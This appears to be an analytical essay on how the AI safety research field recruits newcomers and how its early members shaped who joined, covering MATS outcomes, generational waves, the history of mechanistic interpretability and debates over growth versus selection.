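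Kidd concludes that the field needs more founders and gives researchers too much status relative to founders. He calls his essay "a lot of hot takes" and notes that he is a field-builder himself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, replied that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb a lot of talent, although he thinks sending people there would often have bad results. Kidd's own examples partly support Habryka's point about capacity. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. These are presumably among the fastest-growing teams, because the field would be growing faster than 25 percent a year if most teams grew this quickly.

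Even creating more jobs may not increase research in proportion. In an objection that appears in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Garrett Baker repeated the programmers' saying that nine women cannot make a baby in one month. If an important problem needs years of thought by the same person, hiring ten more people won't solve it ten times as fast, and it would be better to attract one person who is unusually good at that kind of work.

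MATS nevertheless expanded in 2026, moving from two cohorts a year to three and adding a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field. In this case extra money does create more places, though the graduates still have to find work.

### What became of the graduates

Most MATS alumni stay in the field. The first detailed figures come from a MATS survey in early to mid-2024, which 72 alumni of the first four programs (46 percent) answered. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. By 2026 MATS had trained more than 500 people. It reported that year that 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 worked directly on AI safety or security, including some independent researchers living on grants. It also reported that 10 percent had co-founded active start-ups in the field.

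BlueDot takes people at an earlier stage than MATS does. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* cites 37 percent of BlueDot's 2022 participants as now working full-time on AI safety. MATS has a higher success rate, but it admits people who are already much closer to a research job, so the difference doesn't mean BlueDot is less effective. Several MATS participants, including everyone in the pilot, had already taken BlueDot's course, so both organizations can count the same people as successes.

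These figures are gross multipliers. A program that accepts one applicant in 20 should have successful graduates even if it teaches them nothing, because it selects strong applicants, as famous professors do. Kidd acknowledged that he expected most of the founders who came through MATS already wanted to start something.

In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 fellows said MATS had helped them gain better research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can increase the amount of good research. A stronger résumé or a reference may only affect which candidate gets a job, although it also helps employers who would otherwise leave a post empty because they cannot tell who is good.

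The survey had 123 respondents, and MATS describes them as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. Its employment figures are also hard to believe. They imply that about four in five respondents worked at a leading AI company, whereas Kidd's earlier figure for alumni in safety jobs at any for-profit company was 22 percent.

MATS already has the data for a much better test. In summer 2026, each group of mentors ranked its applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last people to get an offer should be very similar to the first who did not. If 80 percent of those who narrowly got an offer and 60 percent of those who narrowly missed one were working on safety three years later, the program would have added about 20 people to the field for every 100 it accepted near the cutoff.

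Some recruits end up making AI more capable instead of safer. One commenter on Kidd's essay had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020. The commenter's clearest influence was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety, then decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

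Kidd estimates that about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's essay, a later comment from MATS gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. If 80 percent work on safety, about 10 percent work on capabilities, perhaps mostly at smaller companies. The commenter thought one typical safety recruit probably makes up for about 100 capabilities recruits, because so few people work on safety. This depends on whether the safety work is useful, which people in the discussion disputed.

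Another participant argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk, so those efforts may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She thinks that without that movement, powerful AI would have arrived only a little later and the world would have been less prepared. Neither side can test this, but the disagreement matters because a large multiplier is good only if most of the growth it produces is useful.

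### When AI does more of the research

The strongest recent doubt about recruiting is that AI may become better at research than the recruits. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who take up AI safety in the following year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems available at the time. The reader expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 and already favored spending less on attracting complete beginners.

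Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of first getting involved. She thought the objection applied mainly to programs for high-school students, and another commenter said that even some of them take less than a year.

Her answer saves the argument only if recruiting succeeds fairly often. Suppose human research stops mattering two years from now, and a recruit needs one year to become useful. A successful month of recruiting then adds at most twelve months of research, so it needs at least a one-in-twelve chance of success to break even, compared with one in 480 for a forty-year career. If training takes two years, recruiting adds no research. The two-year limit would also leave recruits less time to bring in others.

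Other commenters thought research ability was the wrong measure. One argued that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and most of it by helping others understand the risks and what might reduce them. The skeptic agreed that their own objection is much weaker for policy and communications, but replied that recruits who cannot contribute to research will have trouble finding mentors, because mentors gain nothing from working with them. If so, automation could break mentorship chains even while experienced researchers are still useful.

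Kidd expects AI to change which recruits are most valuable. MATS divides technical researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas into new lines of research, iterators run the experiments that develop them, and amplifiers manage teams and help other people do more. In January 2026 employers still mostly wanted iterators, but coding systems were reducing the technical skill needed to contribute, and Kidd predicted that amplifiers would be the most sought-after within a year or two. He also thought more people would be useful for directing teams of AI assistants, which could pursue many ideas at once if someone prepared them well. The skeptic thought AI would soon be able to manage other AI systems at least as well as a person who knew little about safety.

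## How early alignment researchers shape who enters later

Early members of a field can influence who joins it and what newcomers work on, even if they have little effect on how many people join. The first few dozen people in alignment had many chances to do this. They wrote most of the early texts and ran the main forums, and some later gave out grants or chose trainees.

### Four generations

Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sorts the people in AI safety into four waves.

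| Wave | When they joined | Some of the people Ngo names |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Before about 2015 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Anna Salamon, Wei Dai, Shane Legg |
| Old guard | Before about 2015, following the founders | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka |
| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Rohin Shah, Dan Hendrycks, Ngo himself |
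| Newcomers | Since about 2020 | Leo Gao, Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland |

Ngo puts the main break between waves around 2014 and 2015, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a group of entrepreneurs and researchers founded OpenAI, and effective altruists began seriously pushing people toward AI safety. People in later waves often learned from people in earlier ones. Neel Nanda, for example, learned from Olah at Anthropic.

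Ngo says he still has his most insightful conversations with people who were there at the beginning, and he wonders whether anyone in the last two waves could have founded the field. He suggests that effective altruism may have attracted a different sort of person, or that the founders may seem brilliant only because they know their own way of thinking better than anyone else does. McCarthy made a similar point about the pioneers of AI. Ngo learned what counts as an insight about alignment partly from the founders' writing, so his admiration for them may be a founder effect. He also warns that his division of the field into waves is based on "fuzzy intuitions" and gossip.

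In the same discussion, someone recalled that about a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. Friends seem to have recruited each other. The arguments for AI safety alone don't easily explain the difference, since students at the other colleges could read the same books.

### Texts and forums

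A text can make someone worry about a problem without bringing them into the field. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote an essay in 1993 on surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, turning to safety only around 2000. Wei Dai started to worry after reading one of Vinge's novels as a college freshman in 1994, but he assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, so he went into cryptography.

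Yudkowsky's own writing brought in more people, perhaps because by then readers had a group to join. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped them decide to enter the field. Very long essays about rational thinking appeal to some people much more than others, so they also affected what kind of person joined. Some early members think this was good, because in their view people who need a softened message, or need to see respectable people agree first, seldom think clearly about alignment. But these members learned their standards for clear thinking from the same essays.

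Readers who wanted to contribute could post on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. In October 2018 its developers launched the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work. Their stated aims, quoted on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, included discussion among established researchers and the "onboarding of new researchers and contributors". To become a member, a newcomer has to win significant trust from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Having a job in alignment is not enough to qualify, according to Transformer. A talented amateur with no degree can get in under this rule, but it can keep out a professor who publishes only at conferences.

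Job seekers whom early members already know also have an advantage. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, told the magazine that it was much easier to take on someone he knew than "a random person from the internet". When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

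### Grants, mentors and prestige

Outsiders sometimes enter a field because it has money. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the culture of AI safety, gave an example in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. By her account, they thought of this as just another grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. The fund may have had a net multiplier effect if the professors would otherwise have taught that semester, but the fund lasted less than a year.

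Coefficient Giving has had a longer influence. Transformer reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities, while government agencies had little interest in alignment research. When one donor is that important, its staff can act as gatekeepers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field's close ties more credible.

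In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd complains that grantmakers have also sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations. He mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued that building a mass movement would lower the field's quality. If those grantmakers followed such advice, fewer people entered the field because its early members were concerned about who joined.

Mentors pass on their own idea of good research when they choose trainees. One MATS mentor recalled a 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans, spent mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety for three months. For a recent cohort, the mentor therefore looked for fellows who would be happy to do the same. The mentor noted that this may not suit the fellows, whose careers benefit more from a finished project that employers can judge.

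MATS selects its mentors too. A critic accused it of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee, and that a committee of experts had informed the decision. He admitted that choosing the committee introduces some bias, and said MATS deliberately adds some mentors for diversity. The critic, who knew no details of the two cases, conceded that the comment had been harsh and called MATS the best-run organization they had encountered, but still thought it was wrong to defer to a committee if most of the field has the wrong priorities.

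The field used to have little prestige among academics. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of people worried about existential risk as they might be of a religious recruiter. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. In between, some famous people had become supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI much smarter than people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of those on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety.

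Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers prominent figures like Hinton attracted to AI safety. Hinton spoke out a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which also gave researchers a reason to take up safety, so the two effects are hard to separate. Scientific prizes pose the same problem, since they tend to go to topics that may have been about to grow anyway.

Jobs at AI companies offer high pay as well as prestige. Transformer puts the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A student who has never read Yudkowsky may therefore have good reason to learn the methods the companies' safety teams use.

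### How the community makes and spreads its ideas

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues, 2024) examines how four of the community's activities work together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups, concerned with effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Recruiting and research support each other in this community. A student might join a reading group, find the forums through it, take a job at an AI company because of arguments on the forums, and then read the forums' papers in the evening.

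The student is hypothetical, though Hobbhahn's career was fairly similar. The study usefully describes how people enter, but it has no comparison group. Physicists and economists also recruit through student societies, share jargon and hire people they know, so it is hard to tell which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, Ahmed and colleagues also pointed to a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone would end up thinking alike.

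Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. If many people join for the community, the founders' social habits may last longer than their arguments.

### Two communities in interpretability

The clearest documented founder effect in the field concerns the term "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah, one of Ngo's old guard, coined in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. For example, they found that some language models continue the sequence A B A B A with a B because one component finds an earlier A and copies what came after it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term's later history.

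Olah was working on image recognition at the time. Most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and he wanted a name for a different approach. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying how such models work internally for years. They had started a popular workshop on the subject in 2018, and the field's main conference had added a track for it in 2020.

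Most of the newcomers didn't know this work. Many came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they worried about existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, where the older researchers seldom looked. Reading lists in popular beginners' guides often began with work from 2021 or 2022. As a result, people who entered through the alignment community sometimes reinvented older methods, and the older researchers complained about it on social media.

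Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". Strictly, it describes research that finds the causes of a model's behavior in its internal workings. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also mean work by people from the alignment community, whatever their methods, and some people now use it for all interpretability research. In a well-known guide, Nanda classed one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it, which shows how much the label had come to depend on who did the research.

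Saphra and Wiegreffe classed a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered through the alignment community, and as part of the older tradition if they had close ties to the language-processing conferences. Because this sorting did not depend on methods, the close similarity between the two groups' methods is informative. But the study is a history with selected examples rather than a count of papers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older tradition themselves, though they credit the newer group with making the subject popular.

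That popularity led many older researchers to adopt the label. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," Saphra and Wiegreffe write. Olah and his colleagues therefore influenced established researchers as well as new ones. Some of the subject's growth must come from researchers changing labels, as when biochemists became molecular biologists. But the students who arrived wanting to do mechanistic work were new to the subject, and the older name might not have attracted them.

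### Separation from AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who could have been natural colleagues. They classified 6,442 conference papers by whether each matched words from a list of safety terms, a list of ethics terms, or both. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each group were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

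The two camps are separate, but less so than the first figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 had matched words from both lists, so more than half did not belong exclusively to either camp. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the camps are fragile, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. With random labels, the share was still 86.4 percent, so most of this concentration would exist even without a divide.

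The two sides also share some problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more on risks from future capabilities, but both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. If the two sides seldom write together despite this overlap, their different origins are probably part of the reason. Different training could produce the same pattern, since ethics draws more on law and the social sciences.

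*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, mapped collaborations in AI safety and found that people with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. The paper used a deliberately chosen sample rather than a random one, so it cannot show how common these people are.

### Kidd and Habryka on growth and selection

In November 2025 Kidd and Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong about what fast growth does to the field. Kidd says an earlier workshop, run by Habryka's organization in the winter of 2021–22, gave him the contacts he needed to expand MATS.

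Kidd thinks the field can grow quickly and keep its standards. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and advanced programs can turn them down, and forums can moderate more strictly. Most able people don't work on AI safety, so he sees no reason to expect new recruits to be worse than earlier ones. Even if their average quality fell, he would expect the field to achieve more in total.

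Habryka replied that selection becomes harder as the rewards grow. People who want the field's money and status learn to look like good candidates, and rejected applicants may press for lower standards. He compared this with elite universities, which face pressure to admit more people and give higher grades. Machine learning jobs at AI companies are among the most prestigious and best paid in the world, so a program that leads to them will attract many applicants who care little about alignment.

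They also disagreed about the facts. Kidd said MATS had become more selective every year, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved. Habryka thought the typical participant had become worse. He claimed that half of participants could not really explain, at the end of the program, why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said this was wrong, but agreed that participants now spend much more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he thought was good.

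Habryka pointed out that falling acceptance rates cannot settle the matter, because his theory also predicts them. Suppose a program has 100 applicants, half of whom care deeply about alignment, and accepts 33 based only on technical skill. About 17 of the 33 will care deeply. A few years later it has 2,000 applicants, 200 of whom care deeply, and accepts 100 on the same basis. The acceptance rate has fallen from 33 to 5 percent and the fellows are probably much more skilled, but only about 10 of them care deeply, even though four times as many applicants did.

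Mentors' ratings have a similar weakness. Habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly want skilled programmers. Kidd largely accepted this explanation but called it "a feature, not a bug".

A participant in both the fourth and eighth MATS programs gave some support to each side. To them, the eighth group seemed slightly weaker overall, with fewer outstanding people, but the fourth had more people who were very incompetent. Some participants in the eighth had apparently never thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't depend on prestige. The first programs could admit people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and once those people had attended, later programs had to admit more people whose interest was recent.

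Some earlier recruits also knew little about the founders' ideas. Someone who hosted about 60 people at retreats in 2022 and 2023 got to know the views of at least half of them, and thought only two clearly understood the main alignment concepts. The test was strict, but the result suggests that Habryka may remember earlier recruits as better informed than they were.

How fast a field grows matters, as well as selection, because newcomers learn the field's ideas from people who already know them. If nobody leaves and a field grows by 21 percent a year, 32 percent of its members have joined within the past two years. Kidd writes about making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At those rates, 44 to 68 percent of members would have joined within the past two years, and many beginners would be learning mostly from other beginners.

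Habryka offered to bet on how several new safety organizations would turn out, with a panel judging them after five years. The bet would test his judgment of organizations more than his claim about recruits. A commenter suggested a more direct test, a short set of basic alignment questions answered without internet access. If MATS gave every cohort the same questions and had the same mentors rate anonymized projects from different years, it could learn whether understanding had declined and whether research had improved.

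They might still disagree after seeing the results. Habryka doubts that people who don't care about existential risk will do the right work, and thinks that even good mentors often don't know what matters most for the field. Kidd thinks many fellows can be useful by running experiments that others have planned. The mentor who had interned with Evans thought it mattered more whether technical researchers want to understand how intelligence works, and saw little sign of that in the projects at a recent MATS showcase. To choose between these views, someone would have to follow recruits for years and see whether those who had cared most about the original problem did the most useful research on it.

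### Recruits for AI companies

When Kidd called for more founders, Habryka asked whether the most obvious examples weren't the people who had started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Shane Legg, who is on Ngo's list of founders, co-founded DeepMind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, including John Schulman, who had already co-founded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

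Critics outside the field have noticed this too. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it, told Hendrix that the leading AI companies came directly out of the movement. Torres thinks that Google and Microsoft invested for profit, but that the founders started the AI companies because they believed superhuman AI would lead to either utopia or extinction. Without those beliefs, Torres says, hardly anyone would be talking about artificial general intelligence today.

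If this is right, the people who warned about the danger also brought it closer, because they made superhuman AI sound important and achievable, and some of those who listened decided to build it first. Habryka adds that safety researchers at the companies have come under pressure to understate the risks. He also argues that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, which would mean that Anthropic's large safety effort has done little to make its models safer.

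That comparison is weaker than it looks because safety methods spread between developers. For example, Chinese developers can read about reinforcement learning from human feedback and use it in their own models. Two models could then behave equally well because one company's research helped both.

The argument for doing safety research inside AI companies is that researchers need access to the most advanced models and some influence over how developers use them. According to Transformer, DeepMind in the early 2010s gave people more resources and time for alignment research than universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that this had since become harder. A former employee described a large policy, legal and communications staff who check papers for anything unflattering. Having safety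 researchers inside the companies may therefore have helped most in the companies' early years.

Other developers would probably have built powerful language models eventually. Google introduced the transformer, the design behind them, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. So the early alignment community may have mostly affected the timing of AI, like Forsythe's effect on computer science departments. That timing still matters a great deal, because safety researchers are trying to finish their work before dangerous AI arrives.

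A rough calculation shows how speeding up dangerous AI can offset the benefit of adding safety researchers. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety, and a new company adds 100 more for the five years before dangerous AI arrives, contributing 500 extra years of work. If the company also makes dangerous AI arrive six months sooner, the other 1,000 people lose 500 years of work, which cancels the gain. The company would look better if its researchers learned more from advanced models than others could without them, and worse if the 100 would have worked on safety somewhere else. Nobody knows how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of OpenAI or Anthropic, so both sides can choose figures that favor them.

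The possible harm is also a reason to be cautious about recruiting in general. In the LessWrong discussion, the former recruiter whose most clearly successful recruit had gone to work on capabilities at OpenAI pointed out that a single conversation can redirect someone's career, while the recruiter has little idea what the person will do with it. Another participant replied that hiding the problem would have been worse, since people can't solve alignment without first hearing about it, and that many of their early attempts to help will probably fail even if they eventually succeed.

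### Newcomers from ordinary machine learning

Most people who have recently published safety papers at the big conferences have no visible tie to the early network. If they chose the subject without the founders' texts, forums or grants, the founders' influence over who enters the field should be weakening. Saphra's students can now find safety projects in an ordinary computer science department, and some MATS fellows arrive without much interest in existential risk.

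The founders' influence on topics may last longer. Silva found that 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The study's definitions produce much of this contrast. It put each paper into a single category and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would normally count as ethics no matter who wrote it. Newcomers may also have inherited the early community's idea of what counts as safety.

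Interpretability offers better evidence that the influence continues, because people outside the alignment community took up its vocabulary and problems. In 2023, Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts that a model's neurons mix together, and other groups soon published many papers of their own. Researchers in language processing had worked on similar ideas since at least 2018. The later groups may have cared more about a promising method from a leading company than about why Anthropic developed it, so they could take up the early alignment researchers' topic without sharing their concern about catastrophe.

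The early network still controls full-time jobs more than conference papers. A professor can publish on safety without anyone's permission, but someone who wants a grant from Coefficient Giving or a place at MATS has to satisfy people with ties to the earlier waves. The field could end up with a large outer group that chooses its own topics and a smaller core whose members are chosen by the founders' successors.

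If the alignment community lost interest in mechanistic interpretability, its response would help show how independent the outer group is. Dan Hendrycks, one of Ngo's safety scalers, has called the surge of interest in the subject misguided, and Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if the alignment community loses interest, some of the money and many of the researchers will leave, but others will carry on out of curiosity. University researchers with no ties to the early network no longer need its approval if they keep publishing on the subject at the same rate. If they instead move to whatever Anthropic or Coefficient Giving favors next, the founders' successors still influence what they study.
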